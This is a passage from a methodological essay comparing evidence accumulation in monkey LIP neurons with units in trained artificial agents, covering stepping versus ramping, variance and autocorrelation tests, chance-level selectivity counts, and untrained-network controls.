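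These results make it reasonable to expect that animals accumulate evidence in such tasks. They don't show what an artificial network learns, but a researcher can run the same tests on a network.

### The agents' 80.3% ceiling

Wispinski and colleagues recognise that speed and accuracy can't rule out extrema detection, but they use an accuracy ceiling from their hand-built motion detector to argue that their agents consider more than one sample. The detector was right 80.3% of the time with one sample and 86.2% with two. The trained agents averaged 93.3%.

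The 80.3% ceiling applies to one sample taken at a fixed time, but the agents choose when to answer and could beat it by waiting for a good sample. For a rough estimate of the gain, suppose each sample has a standard deviation of 1 and a mean of five times the coherence. An observer using one fixed sample is then right 80.4% of the time, averaged over the six nonzero coherences, which almost matches the hand-built detector. An extrema detector with thresholds at ±2 is right 90.9% of the time. Raising the thresholds to ±2.5 increases this to 92.4%, but the observer then waits for an average of 74 samples, or more than a second, when the motion is weakest. Even 93.3% is therefore hard to interpret without the response times.

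Results from Wispinski and colleagues' control agents confirm that the ceiling doesn't test for accumulation. Nine agents had an ordinary layer in place of the recurrent one, and another nine kept the recurrent layer but were trained on dots that always moved together.

| Agents | Accuracy compared with 80.3% | Example unit just before the answer |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Recurrent, trained with noise | Higher (93.3%) | Changes gradually |
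| Not recurrent, trained with noise | Higher | Changes only on the last step |
| Recurrent, trained without noise | No clear difference on average | Not reported |

The agents without recurrence exceeded the ceiling and learned the task faster than the recurrent agents, and their speed and accuracy changed with coherence in a similar way. This behaviour did not show that they had no memory. The only sign was the example unit's sudden change on the last step.

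Without recurrence, an agent's most probable action depends only on the current input. While the dots are on, the other inputs stay the same, so the agent must answer the first time the latest four frames cross some fixed boundary. This strategy is extrema detection, regardless of how the agent's units behave. The comparison therefore shows that an agent can do this task well without accumulating evidence, but not that the recurrent agents do accumulate it, since a recurrent layer could learn the same strategy. The gradual change in the recurrent agent's example unit is better evidence of accumulation, although averaging over trials could make a sudden jump look gradual if it came at varying times before the answer.

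It is harder to tell which strategy the agents trained without noise learned. In training, one displacement always gave them the answer and waiting only reduced the value of the reward, so they had no reason to learn to accumulate. When tested on noisy dots, they were about as accurate on average as the one-sample detector. That is consistent with using one sample, but an agent with poorer filters could reach the same accuracy by combining several. Individual agents could also differ in ways the average doesn't show. The result supports the claim that noise in training matters for performance on noisy motion, but identifying the agents' strategy would require examining their internal activity.

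A fairer ceiling would be the best accuracy that any extrema detector could achieve. Hyafil and colleagues calculated this ceiling for each of their nine human participants, and six exceeded theirs. For the agents, the calculation would also have to hold the average response time fixed, because an extrema detector can be very accurate if it takes long enough to respond.

Another test is to add up the evidence that came before the answer. An accumulator with a fixed threshold answers at about the same total on fast and slow trials. An extrema detector doesn't answer at any particular total. In the example with a mean of 0.5, the samples it ignores average 0.38, so the total grows the longer the observer waits. An accumulator with a falling threshold would show the opposite trend, with smaller totals on slow trials.

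### Do single LIP neurons ramp or step?

Suppose a neuron's firing rate jumps from 20 to 60 spikes per second on every trial, and the jump is equally likely at any time between 200 and 600 milliseconds after motion onset. The average over trials rises in a straight line from 20 to 60, although the neuron never fires at an intermediate rate. In 2015, Latimer and colleagues argued that many LIP neurons behave like this, with a rate that steps up or down once during the decision, at a time that varies from trial to trial.

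Latimer and colleagues fitted a stepping model and a diffusion model to the single-trial spikes of 40 neurons. The stepping model did better for about three quarters of them, and for 12 of 16 neurons from Roitman and Shadlen's experiment. Zylberberg and Shadlen describe this analysis in *Cause for pause before leaping to conclusions about stepping* and dispute its conclusion.

The objection is that the diffusion model had an upper limit at which the firing rate stopped changing, but no lower one. When the evidence goes against a neuron's preferred choice, its recorded firing rate falls and then levels off at around 10 spikes per second. The stepping model can reproduce this by stepping down to 10, but in the diffusion model a falling rate kept drifting towards zero. Any spikes late in the trial then counted heavily against the diffusion model, even though they came after the decision and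 had no bearing on how the neuron had reached its low rate.

Zylberberg and Shadlen tested this using Latimer and colleagues' code. When they simulated neurons whose rates diffused, the comparison correctly favoured diffusion in all but one of the simulated data sets. When they added a constant 10 spikes per second to the same kind of simulation, the comparison strongly favoured stepping. They then removed a similar background from the 16 real neurons, and the number for which the comparison favoured diffusion rose from four to eight.

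This shows convincingly that the original comparison was biased. It doesn't show that LIP neurons diffuse, since half of the 16 still favoured stepping, and Zylberberg and Shadlen did not fit a corrected diffusion model. They say other problems also biased the comparison, which Shadlen and others had raised in a published comment. Latimer and colleagues replied to that comment, but, according to Zylberberg and Shadlen, did not address the missing lower limit. (Shadlen helped to develop the accumulation account, so this is a view from one side of the dispute.)

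Alexander Huk and Jonathan Pillow, who co-wrote the stepping paper, also worked on a later study by Hyafil and colleagues. The researchers plotted the average firing of LIP neurons against early and late evidence and found the straight lines expected of a sum, so the neurons are unlikely to reflect a single snapshot or extreme sample. But a neuron would also produce straight lines if it stepped up with a probability that depended on the total evidence, so the plot doesn't show whether the neurons ramp or step.

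Both descriptions could also be right at different scales. *Cortical circuit-based lossless neural integrator for perceptual decision-making*, which describes a simulated circuit, points out that a population's activity can ramp even if its individual neurons step. If many neurons step at different times, the number in the high state grows gradually and can represent a running total. So an artificial unit that ramps smoothly on every trial might be a good match for a group of LIP neurons but a poor match for any one of them.

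### Recording a single decision

One neuron produces too few spikes in a few hundred milliseconds for researchers to estimate its firing rate on a single trial. They can average over neurons instead of trials, but they need to record many neurons with the same response field simultaneously. Trautmann and colleagues explain that this was difficult in LIP because neurons with similar response fields are not grouped together. Long probes with hundreds of recording sites made these recordings possible.

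Steinemann and colleagues (2024) used such probes in *Direct observation of the neural computations underlying a single decision*. Over eight sessions, they recorded 1,084 LIP neurons, 54 to 203 at a time, while two monkeys performed the reaction-time version of the task. They did not select neurons by their responses beforehand, but afterwards used a delayed eye-movement task and passive viewing of the dots to find which neurons had response fields over a choice target or over the motion.

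| Group of LIP neurons | Average share of those recorded |
| --- | --- |
| Response field over the target on the opposite side from the recorded hemisphere (contralateral) | 14.5% |
| Response field over the target on the same side (ipsilateral) | 7.2% |
| Response field over the dots, prefers leftward motion | 4.2% |
| Response field over the dots, prefers rightward motion | 2.5% |

More than 70% of the neurons belonged to none of these groups. The classic experiments would have studied neurons like those in the first row, after moving a target into the centre of each neuron's response field.

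Steinemann and colleagues reduced the activity of all the neurons to one number at each moment by taking a weighted sum. One set of weights made the sum as close as possible to a straight ramp on each trial. Another came from principal component analysis, which finds the weighted sum that captures the most variation. A third averaged only the contralateral-target neurons, which made up between 9% and 21% of the neurons in a session. All three gave similar results. The signal had the familiar ramps when averaged over trials, but on single trials it wandered up and down, and signals from trials with the same coherence drifted apart.

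The signal's wandering also predicted the monkey's choice and reaction time. The researchers took trials with weak motion and reaction times of at least 670 milliseconds, and removed the average effect of motion strength and direction. When the signal was higher between 200 and 500 milliseconds after motion onset, the monkey was more likely to choose the contralateral target and chose it sooner. This relation grew stronger with time. After the researchers accounted for the signal at 550 milliseconds, earlier values added much less to the prediction. A running total should behave this way, because its later value already includes the earlier evidence. The earlier values still added some information, but they added a similar amount in a simulated accumulator read out through a few noisy neurons.

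They also trained one decoder to predict the choice and another to predict whether the monkey would look at the contralateral target within the next 150 milliseconds. They trained the second decoder only on trials in which the monkey chose the contralateral target, yet it predicted which target the monkey would choose almost as well as the first decoder did. This suggests that the same signal determines both what the monkey chooses and when, as the drift-diffusion model requires.

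The neurons with response fields over the dots behaved more like MT neurons. They began to distinguish the directions about 100 milliseconds after motion onset, roughly 100 milliseconds before the contralateral-target neurons did. Their activity depended on coherence but did not reach a common level before the saccade, and its weak relation to choice did not grow with time. When the difference between the leftward and rightward groups was larger than usual, the contralateral-target neurons tended to be more active later. This correlation is consistent with accumulation inside LIP but can't establish it.

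LIP seems to contain some neurons that represent momentary evidence and others that represent accumulated evidence. A recurrent layer with both kinds of unit would resemble LIP more closely than one in which every unit ramped. The researchers had to test response fields separately to identify the two groups, because a neuron's weight in the ramp signal hardly indicated whether its response field was over a target.

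Two brain areas can also have similar average activity but different dynamics on single trials. *A neural mechanism for terminating decisions* reports this for LIP and the superior colliculus in this task, where their averages are similar except for a large burst in the colliculus before the saccade.

### Variance and autocorrelation

In a diffusion process with no coherent motion, the variance of a perfect accumulator's total should grow in proportion to time. If each sample has a variance of 1, the total has a variance of i after i samples.

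The total after j samples, where j is larger than i, consists of the earlier total plus new, independent samples. The covariance of the two totals is therefore i, the variance of the part they share. Dividing by their standard deviations, √i and √j, gives their correlation across trials:

r(i, j) = i / √(i × j) = √(i / j)

The correlation between totals falls as they get further apart. It is 0.71 between the first and second, 0.50 between the first and fourth, and 0.41 between the first and sixth. The correlation between neighbouring totals rises during the trial, reaching 0.91 between the fifth and sixth, because the samples they share make up more of each total.

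Other processes give different values. The table includes the leaky accumulator, which keeps a fraction λ of its total at each step, and a signal that rises or falls linearly, with a slope that varies between trials.

| Process | Variance at step 6 (step 1 = 1) | r(1, 2) | r(1, 6) | r(5, 6) |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Latest sample only | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Leaky, λ = 0.5 | 1.3 | 0.45 | 0.03 | 0.50 |
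| Leaky, λ = 0.9 | 3.8 | 0.67 | 0.30 | 0.86 |
| Perfect accumulator | 6 | 0.71 | 0.41 | 0.91 |
| Straight line, random slope | 36 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| One sudden step | 6 | 0.71 | 0.41 | 0.91 |

The last row is a problem for the test. Suppose the signal stays at zero until it steps up or down with equal probability, and the step is equally likely to come at any time. Its variance is proportional to the chance that it has already stepped, which grows steadily. The covariance between two times depends on the chance that it had stepped by the earlier one. Diffusion produces exactly the same pattern. Variance and autocorrelation can therefore rule out a signal that only follows the latest sample, but they can't always tell diffusion from stepping.

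Steinemann and colleagues applied the test to the ramp-weighted signal at six times during the first 300 milliseconds of accumulation, using 5,927 trials with coherences of 0% or 3.2%. The variance grew, but less steeply at later times. They attribute the slowing to the decision threshold and to firing rates being unable to fall below zero. The correlations were close to those expected from diffusion.

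The researchers adjusted the predicted correlations because each value was an average over 51 milliseconds, and averaging makes neighbouring values more alike. By their formula, the first two values of a perfect accumulator should have a correlation of 0.75, compared with 0.58 for the totals at the midpoints of the same two windows. They also scaled down the measured variance, because some of it came from random spiking and not from the decision, and chose the scaling factor that gave the best fit. Fitting this factor makes the agreement somewhat less impressive, although a single factor can't produce an arbitrary pattern across 15 correlations.

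The stronger evidence against a single shared step is that the signal visibly wandered on individual trials. It is harder to rule out that different neurons step at different times, because combining their activity would smooth out the steps. These recordings therefore support diffusion in the population much more directly than in individual neurons. How far the result generalises is also uncertain. *Behavioral demands organize a decision process into distinct yet coordinated neural representations* examines whether LIP has this simple decision signal only when the monkey reports its decision with a single action.

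### Running the tests on a network

Wispinski and colleagues do not report variance or autocorrelation tests. Their agents have no internal noise, but the tests would still work because the dots are random. At 0% coherence, each new set of dots gives the network a different sequence of chance left and right motion, and an accumulating unit's activity should diffuse as it adds up that motion.

A researcher would show an agent many such trials, keeping the dots on as in the pulse test so that the threshold doesn't limit the variance. The researcher would then read each LSTM unit's internal memory at regular intervals, calculate its variance across trials, and compare its correlations to √(i/j).

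The agent sees four frames at a time, so inputs from neighbouring steps share frames, and even a unit with no memory would be correlated with itself over short intervals. Taking readings at least four frames apart avoids this. A running total's correlations would still differ slightly from √(i/j), because successive inputs aren't fully independent. A better benchmark is a running total calculated from the agent's own MT-like units on the same trials.

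Stepping is much easier to detect in a network than in a neuron, because the researcher can read a unit's activity exactly instead of inferring it from spikes. One simple measure is the unit's largest single change in activity during a trial, divided by the sum of the sizes of all its changes. This share is 100% for a unit that steps once and a small fraction for a unit that accumulates 20 samples of similar size. Since the researcher knows how the dots moved, they can also regress the unit's final activity on the net motion at each earlier moment, which can distinguish a perfect accumulator from a leaky one. This regression may not rule out extrema detection, because the decisive sample comes at a different time on each trial, so the weights can be nearly equal across the trial.

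Some networks, including those of Song et al., have internal noise. If a researcher gives such a network exactly the same evidence many times, any spread between the repeats comes from that noise. The spread should grow over time if the network accumulates the noise along with the evidence. Showing different evidence on each trial adds variation due to the stimulus. Neuroscientists can similarly show a monkey the same dots repeatedly, but they still have to separate the variability of spiking from that of the running total.

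A unit could pass all of these tests while adding up something that has no effect on the answer, such as accidental changes in the number of visible dots. The researcher should also check whether the unit's activity predicts the choice and response time among trials with the same coherence, as the LIP signal did. In a noise-free agent, the state of the whole LSTM layer at any moment and the remaining frames together determine the answer. If a single unit carried the entire running total, its earlier activity would not improve the prediction once its current activity was known. Any improvement would mean that other units carry part of the total.

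## Setting chance levels and controls for the count of matching units

Some units pass a selectivity criterion by chance. Many more may pass because the criterion is so easy that units in a network with random weights would pass it too. A count such as "75% of units" is hard to interpret without an estimate of how many units pass for each reason.

### What luck can explain

A regression with a threshold of p < 0.05 passes 5% of units whose activity is unrelated to coherence. Wispinski and colleagues run two regressions on each unit, one per direction, and count the unit if either passes. If the tests are independent, such a unit fails both with probability 0.95 × 0.95 = 0.9025, so the rule counts 9.75% of these units by chance. That would be about 6 of the 64 MT-like units or 12 of the 128 LSTM units in one agent, with standard deviations across agents of about 2 and 3 units. The published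 percentages correspond to 48 and 93 units, far more than chance would produce.

Luck is an even worse explanation for the label "both". An unresponsive unit has a 1 in 400 chance of passing both tests, but over 60% of the units in each layer passed both.

False positives matter more for the small groups of units labelled as selective for only one direction. The LSTM units that failed both tests make up 27.1% of the layer. If all of them were unresponsive, they would be 90.25% of the unresponsive units, so unresponsive units would make up 30% of the layer. The rule would wrongly label 9.5% of these unresponsive units, or 2.9% of the layer, as selective for exactly one direction. The published figure is 6.9%, so chance could account for about two fifths of the units with that label. For the MT-like units, the same calculation gives about a fifth.

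Correcting for two tests is easy. *Robust and distributed neural representation of action values* (Shin, Jang and colleagues, 2021) also counts a neuron if it passes either of two tests, but requires p < 0.025 in each, which lowers the rate expected by chance to 4.9%. A researcher who wants to single out one LSTM unit needs a much stricter threshold. Two tests on each of 128 units make 256 tests, and dividing 0.05 by 256 gives a threshold of about 0.0002.

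### Significance and effect size

As Wispinski and colleagues describe the procedure, each regression fits a line to a unit's mean activity at seven coherences, so it has seven data points however many trials there are. With seven points, p falls below 0.05 when the correlation between mean activity and coherence is stronger than about 0.75. Extra trials make each point more precise, and a mean over 500 trials has 1/22 of the noise of a single trial. Since the agents also have no internal noise, almost any roughly linear dependence on coherence is significant, however slight.

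An effect size measures how large a difference is, whereas a p-value measures how surprising that difference would be if the conditions didn't really differ. One common effect size is the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve (AUC), which is the probability that a random trial from one condition gives a higher value than a random trial from another. An AUC of 50% means the unit can't distinguish the conditions, and 100% means their values never overlap. Britten and colleagues' rule for comparing spike counts in MT measured the same quantity.

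The table shows four invented units, whose activity has a standard deviation of 1 across trials at each coherence. The AUC compares trials at 0% and 100% coherence. The last two columns give each unit's chance of passing one regression.

| Invented unit | Change from 0% to 100% coherence | AUC | Passes with 20 trials per coherence | Passes with 500 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Unresponsive | 0 | 50% | 5% | 5% |
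| Weak | 0.2 | 56% | 10% | 88% |
| Strong, linear | 3 | 98% | Nearly always | Nearly always |
| Strong, levels off early | 3 | 98% | Almost never | Almost never |

The weak unit is barely better than chance at telling motion from noise, yet it usually counts as selective with 500 trials, only because the researcher recorded it for longer. The last unit has mean activities of 0, 1.5 and 2.4 at the three lowest coherences and 3 at all the others. It distinguishes weak motion from none better than any other unit in the table, but a straight line fits its activity badly (the correlation is 0.55), and it won't count as selective however many trials are run.

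The stricter threshold of 0.0002 would exclude most weak units at 500 trials, since it requires a correlation of about 0.97. But nearly all of them would pass again with 10,000 trials per coherence, which are easy to simulate. Setting a minimum effect size before looking at the units is a better safeguard.

AUC can make a network unit look too selective compared with a neuron, because a unit without internal noise separates two conditions more cleanly than a neuron with the same average response. The researcher can add noise that matches the variability of real spike counts, or compare the average response curves instead.

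Measuring a unit's selectivity on the same trials used to choose it can also overstate the result, so the researcher should test it on held-out trials. If 128 units don't respond to direction at all and each is tested on 20 leftward and 20 rightward trials, the unit that best separates the two sets will have an AUC of about 76%, but its expected AUC on new trials is 50%. With 500 trials per direction, the best unit would reach only about 55%. The problem is therefore worst in small data sets, but it can also occur with an agent if the analysis uses a rare kind of trial, such as errors at high coherence.

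### What an untrained network would score

Even a large effect may have nothing to do with training. The control is a network with the same architecture but random weights, tested with the same dots and the same rule. Wispinski and colleagues trained control agents without recurrence or without noisy motion, but do not report counts for untrained agents.

We have good reason to expect a high count of matching MT-like units. In the test displays, a coherent dot jumps three pixels between the first and fourth frames. A filter spans five by five pixels and all four frames, so it covers both appearances of the dot at ten positions. At each position, the network adds the filter's weights for the two appearances and sets the result to zero if it is negative. If the weights are 0.4 and −0.3, the result is 0.1. If the two dots are unrelated and far apart, the filter covers them separately, and they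 contribute 0.4 and 0, for a total of 0.4. Coherent motion therefore lowers the unit's activity in proportion to the number of coherent dots.

The effect disappears only if the two weights in each of the ten pairs have the same sign, which has a 1 in 1,024 chance of happening in a random filter. With 500 trials per condition, nearly all untrained MT-like units should therefore pass both regressions, and the count might be higher than after training.

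The untrained units should still differ from the trained ones in how their activity changes with coherence. If the filters have no constant term at the start, as is common, coherent motion can only lower a unit's activity, whichever way the dots move. In the main example from the trained agents, activity rises with coherence for one direction and falls for the other. Opposite slopes for the two directions would therefore be evidence of training, but sensitivity to coherence alone would not.

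The control needs several untrained agents, because random networks vary. Shuffling the trained weights within each layer would also help. The shuffled network keeps the range of weights that training produced but loses their arrangement, so a difference between it and the trained agent can't come from larger weights alone.

### Selectivity in a random recurrent network

The best evidence on untrained recurrent layers comes from a different task. *Randomly connected networks generate emergent selectivity and predict decoding properties* (Sederberg and Nemenman, 2019) simulated an experiment in which rodents judged whether a one-second train of flashes or clicks was fast or slow. Recordings from the rodents' posterior parietal cortex had shown that the activity of both excitatory and inhibitory neurons predicted the choice. One explanation was that the cortex contains specially wired pools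 of neurons for each choice.

Sederberg and Nemenman built networks without such pools and did not train them. Each had 400 excitatory and 100 inhibitory neurons, and any two neurons had a 20% chance of being connected, with random strength. On every trial, the same randomly chosen fifth of the excitatory neurons received 8 or 16 pulses at random times. The researchers made the pulses in slow trains about twice as strong, so that the network's average activity was the same for both rates and could not be used to tell them apart.

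One study compared each neuron's AUC for fast against slow trains with the values obtained after shuffling the trial labels. A neuron counted as selective if its AUC fell outside the middle 95% of the shuffled values, so 5% of unresponsive neurons would be expected to count as selective by chance. On average over 14 networks, 36% of excitatory and 35% of inhibitory neurons were selective, with individual networks ranging from 14% to 82%.

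Most of this selectivity was weak. The average AUC was 4 percentage points from chance, compared with 5 to 8 in the recordings. But a linear decoder that combined the neurons reached 69% to 86% accuracy on held-out trials across networks, compared with about 70% to 85% in the experiments. Pairs of neurons with the same preference also had more similar fluctuations than pairs with opposite preferences, as in the animals.

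When the researchers changed the pulse rates to 10 and 20 per second, 22% of neurons on average gained or lost selectivity. They propose changing the rates as a test for the brain, since this should leave the pools intact if the cortex has dedicated pools for each choice. The same test would work on a trained agent, for example by changing the dot speed.

The result undermines using 5% or 9.75% as the baseline for a recurrent layer. It doesn't provide a replacement figure for the Wispinski agents, because the task, architecture and criterion all differ. In the study, "choice" meant the correct label for the stimulus, and the simulated networks made no choices of their own, so the study can't show whether random neurons would predict an animal's errors.

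The networks also didn't need to accumulate evidence, because slow trains had stronger pulses and the first pulse was enough to give the answer. The decoder reached its best accuracy within about 100 milliseconds. The study is therefore a good control for the published LSTM rule, which also uses a single early sample, but a poor one for tests that follow a unit over many samples. Those tests need their own untrained controls, because a random recurrent layer can retain its input for a while.

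### Place cells without a sense of place

Navigation research has already had a dispute of this kind. Place cells are neurons in the hippocampus that fire when an animal is in a particular location, and head-direction cells fire when it faces a particular direction. Luo, Mok and Love (2024), in *The inevitability and superfluousness of cell types in spatial cognition*, looked for both in networks built to recognise objects in photographs. They moved a camera through a virtual room, took 24 views at each of 289 locations, and applied criteria from neuroscience to the networks' units.

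Many units met the criteria for place cells, head-direction cells or both, but so did units in networks with random weights. Removing the units that best met the criteria reduced a linear decoder's accuracy in estimating the camera's location only slightly, about as much as removing the same number of units at random.

One reviewer, in the reviews published with *The inevitability and superfluousness of cell types in spatial cognition*, objected that the criteria for place cells seemed looser than those usually applied to real neurons. Most of the tuned units also depended on viewing direction, whereas many hippocampal neurons do not. The reviewer argued that any conclusion about the brain would require showing that real place cells are quantitatively no better than the control units. Luo and colleagues replied that they were offering a null model, not a model of the brain.

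The reviewer is right that the networks don't show that place cells are unimportant. But the null model is enough for counting artificial units, because if many units meet a criterion in a network that never learned the function, finding such units in a trained network is not evidence that it learned the function.

The share also depends heavily on the method when the units are real neurons. Grijseels, Shaw and colleagues (2021), in *Choice of method of place cell classification determines the population of cells*, compared ways of identifying place cells from calcium imaging and found that different methods select different cells. *All active hippocampal pyramidal cells are place cells* (2025) estimates the fraction by comparing recordings from mice with simulated data, and concludes that in familiar surroundings every active neuron in the recorded region is a place cell. If that is right,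 most of the "non-place cells" in earlier counts were classified that way because of the criterion used.

### Slow drifts mistaken for values

The second precedent concerns action values, an animal's estimates of the reward it can expect from each of its options. Several groups had reported that 10–40% of neurons in the striatum represent the value of one particular action. *Striatal action-value neurons reconsidered* (Elber-Dorozko and Loewenstein, 2018) tested the usual method of identifying these neurons on simulated data. The method classified 42% of the simulated neurons as representing action values, both when they did represent them and when their firing rates drifted at random.

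The method even found "value neurons" in recordings from unrelated experiments. When tested against action values from a simulated learner, 36% of neurons from a monkey's motor cortex and 23% from the auditory cortex of anaesthetised rats qualified as value neurons. Learned values and firing rates both change slowly, so they often rise or fall together for a while by chance. The regressions assume that trials are independent, so every trial in that stretch counts as separate evidence of a relationship. Doubling the number of blocks left false positives as common as before, and theory predicts that longer experiments make them more common for neurons whose firing rates drift.

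Elber-Dorozko and Loewenstein proposed comparing each neuron's activity with the action values from its own session and from many other sessions, and counting the neuron only if the relation is unusually strong for its own session. Under this test, 10% of the drifting neurons passed, as expected by chance, while 29% of the true value neurons still passed. In real recordings from the basal ganglia, which include the striatum, the share of neurons counted fell from 32% to 3.6%.

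Shin and colleagues replied by reanalyzing their own recordings. They agreed that the standard tests count too many neurons as signaling value, but with stricter tests they still found more value signals than chance predicts in several brain areas, including the striatum. They also argued that comparing sessions can be too strict when all the sessions follow a similar pattern of rewards, because the values from another session then resemble those from the correct one.

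Drift between trials can't explain the Wispinski counts, because the weights are frozen during testing and the LSTM layer starts each trial from zero. But a similar problem can arise within a trial if a researcher correlates an LSTM unit's activity with the running total of motion at every time step. With strong motion the total nearly always climbs, so a unit that only tracked elapsed time would correlate with it too. The equivalent of Elber-Dorozko and Loewenstein's test is to correlate the unit's activity with running totals from other trials of the same coherence and direction. If the unit really accumulates motion, its activity should correlate best with the total from its own trial.

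They describe another error that applies directly to the agents. Some simulated neurons represented the probability of choosing one action over the other, which depends on both action values, but the method classified 38% of them as representing only one value. Noise had hidden the relation to the other value, and the method treated the non-significant result as evidence that no relation existed. Labeling an agent's unit "selective for one direction only" relies on the same inference.

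### One example beside an average

Wispinski and colleagues present a figure showing one MT-like unit and one LSTM unit from what they call a representative agent, beside published averages of MT and LIP neurons. The resemblance is striking, and most readers will remember it rather than the count of matching units. But ten agents contain 640 MT-like units and 1,280 LSTM units, so a researcher could find a good likeness even if such units were rare.

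Experimenters also selected the LIP neurons in the figure, usually keeping those that went on firing while the monkey waited to make an eye movement. *Integration of Sensory and Reward Information during Perceptual Decision-Making* reports that about a third of the LIP neurons encountered did this. The figure therefore compares one selected unit with the average of a selected minority of neurons. Both curves look cleaner than a typical LIP neuron's because averaging smooths out differences between neurons and the single unit has no noise.

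Wispinski and colleagues' supplement gives a fairer impression because it includes units with no selectivity and units that respond the same way to both directions. Choosing examples by a rule, such as the units at the 10th, 50th and 90th percentiles of effect size, would be better still. A researcher could also average all the units, as physiologists average neurons. Since some units prefer leftward motion and others rightward, the researcher first has to align them by preferred direction, and should identify that direction from trials left out of the average. Otherwise even an unresponsive unit will seem to have a preference, by about 0.8 standard errors on average, and the average of many such units will look convincingly selective.

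### Two percentages with different denominators

Comparing the 72.9% figure for LSTM units directly with the 21.7% of LIP neurons in *Direct observation of the neural computations underlying a single decision* that had response fields over one target or the other would be misleading, because the agents would seem to resemble LIP more closely than LIP's own neurons do.

The 21.7% is a share of whichever neurons the probe recorded. LIP is involved in eye movements to many places, and two targets cover only a small part of the visual field, so most of its neurons have little to do with this decision. The share would change if the experimenters moved the targets. The LSTM percentage comes from a layer that has only ever had one task, with two answers and no locations to represent. Adding 128 idle units to the layer would halve the percentage to 36% without changing the agent's behavior.

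The numerators differ as well. The neural count includes neurons with a response field over a target, which doesn't guarantee that they accumulate evidence, while the LSTM count includes units whose activity depends on coherence, regardless of location. The neural count also varies with the criterion. Trautmann and colleagues describe a session with 203 LIP neurons, 17 of which had response fields over the left target. *Direct observation* also lists a session with 203 neurons, presumably the same one, but its percentage for the contralateral target works out to 27 neurons.

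A fair comparison would apply the same test to the LSTM units and the LIP neurons. A researcher could regress each recorded LIP neuron's early change in firing rate on coherence, then report the share that passes among all neurons and among those with a response field over a target. The second share is more comparable to the LSTM count because it excludes neurons that the task doesn't involve. The number of trials would also have to match. The monkeys averaged 2,228 trials per session, while each agent had 7,000, and with more trials even a weak response is likely to pass.

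## Comparing whole populations instead of chosen units

The firing of many LIP neurons can depend at once on the motion, the coming eye movement, the expected reward and what is on the screen, and the mixture differs from cell to cell. Counting matching units misses this because it treats each unit as if it had a single function. If a decision is spread over many neurons in this way, comparing a whole recurrent layer with a whole LIP population may reveal more than searching for units whose activity ramps.

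### Mixed signals in LIP

In the standard task, a choice target stays inside the neuron's response field throughout the trial. *Signal Multiplexing and Single-Neuron Computations in Lateral Intraparietal Area During Decision-Making* (Meister, Hennig and Huk, 2013) measured how much of the LIP response comes from that target. The targets stayed on in half of the trials, and in the other half they flashed for 100 milliseconds and disappeared before the dots came on. The monkeys got 78–80% of trials right in both conditions, but the neurons fired about 25% less without the targets. All 47 neurons in this comparison had passed the usual screening for lasting activity, and in a simple memory task their firing changed little whether or not the target stayed on. So a large part of an LIP neuron's firing during a decision may only be a response to the target in its response field.

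The targets also affected the response to the dots. With the targets on, stronger motion lowered the average firing rate whichever way the dots moved, an effect the Texas thesis also describes. This effect obscured the familiar ramps until the researchers separated it out. In ten more neurons, they included trials without targets, and the effect largely disappeared on those trials, so it probably comes from the display and has little to do with the decision. The Wispinski display never contains targets, so the recurrent units that respond to coherence regardless of direction need another explanation.

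Meister and colleagues also recorded neurons that the usual screening would have excluded, which brought the total to 80. They sorted the neurons into six groups by the time course of their firing. Many of these time courses did not look like a running total, although the average over neurons did. (The researchers settled on six groups by comparing the results for several numbers, so the groups describe the variety but aren't evidence of six types of cell.)

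Suppose the difference in firing between the two choices, measured at four moments, is 0, 3, 2, 1 for one neuron, 0, 0, 4, 2 for another and 0, 0, 0, 6 for a third. None of these differences rises steadily, but their average does (0, 1, 2, 3). A recurrent layer could likewise represent a running total even if none of its units passes a test for ramping.

LIP firing also carries a signal about reward. In *Integration of Sensory and Reward Information during Perceptual Decision-Making*, each target turned blue or red before the dots appeared, to show whether correctly choosing it would earn one or two units of juice. The 82 LIP neurons fired more when both targets were worth two units than when both were worth one, even though this didn't affect which target the monkeys chose. When the rewards differed, firing started higher if the target with the larger reward was in the response field, but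 it rose at the same rate for the first 200 milliseconds of the build-up, so the reward seemed to shift the starting point of the accumulation but not its speed.

The experimenters used regression to count the neurons that reflected the coherence, the value of the target in the response field or the value of the other target. Late in the motion period, about as many neurons reflected two or three of these factors as reflected only one. Soon after the motion ended, most reflected more than one. The Wispinski agents earn the same reward for either direction, so their units' activity can't mix a difference in value with the evidence. A clean ramp should therefore be easier to find in these units than in LIP neurons.

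Some LIP neurons also carry signals about a decision before the monkey can plan an eye movement. Huk and Meister describe an experiment in which each direction of motion corresponded to a target of a particular colour, and the monkey sometimes learned only later where each colour was. Most decision signals appeared once the monkey knew where to look, but some neurons carried them earlier.

### A small group with the decision signal

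Michael Shadlen's group emphasises order over variety. According to *Behavioral demands organize a decision process into distinct yet coordinated neural representations*, a small, identifiable pool of neurons, those whose response fields cover the choice target, dominates the decision signal in the standard task. This conclusion comes from *Direct observation of the neural computations underlying a single decision*.

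The two views conflict less than they seem to. Meister and colleagues put a target in the response field of every neuron they studied, so their varied neurons would mostly belong to this pool. The pool's average can follow the accumulated evidence even if individual neurons respond differently. In a network, the average of a group of units may therefore be a fairer counterpart to the LIP signal than the single unit that most resembles it.

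Which neurons belong to the pool also depends on what the monkey has to do. In *Behavioral demands*, monkeys used separate eye movements to report when they had decided and what they had decided. The researchers trained one decoder to predict when the first eye movement was coming and another to predict the choice. Each decoder used a weighted sum of the neurons' activity, and the two sets of weights were almost unrelated, with a cosine similarity of about 0.01 or 0.02 in each monkey (0 means unrelated and 1 means identical up to scale).

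Of the neurons that contributed to either decoder, 14% contributed to both in one monkey and 27% in the other. This overlap was no smaller than in shuffled data, so it is about what one would expect if contributing to one decoder were independent of contributing to the other. The small overlap is good evidence against one shared signal for both reports, but weaker evidence that LIP actively keeps the two groups of neurons separate.

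The decision signal can even move from one set of neurons to another. In *Decision formation in parietal cortex transcends a fixed frame of reference*, So and Shadlen (2022) had monkeys move their eyes while a decision was still forming. Each eye movement changed which neurons had response fields over the targets. The population kept the signal even as single neurons lost it, because the active neurons passed the information to those that would become active next. In a recording from only one neuron, the accumulation of evidence would have appeared to stop partway through the decision.

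### The same information on different axes

Suppose one unit carries the momentary evidence, m, and another carries the accumulated evidence, a. The first looks like an MT neuron and the second like an LIP neuron. Now replace them with two units that carry mixtures:

u = (m + a) / √2

v = (m − a) / √2

The replacement loses no information, because m and a can be recovered from u and v using m = (u + v) / √2 and a = (u − v) / √2. If the next layer's weights change to match, the network produces exactly the same outputs as before. On a graph with m on one axis and a on the other, the replacement only turns the axes by 45 degrees and flips one of them.

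The units themselves look quite different. The table shows five samples of steady motion, each of strength 1, followed by a step with no motion.

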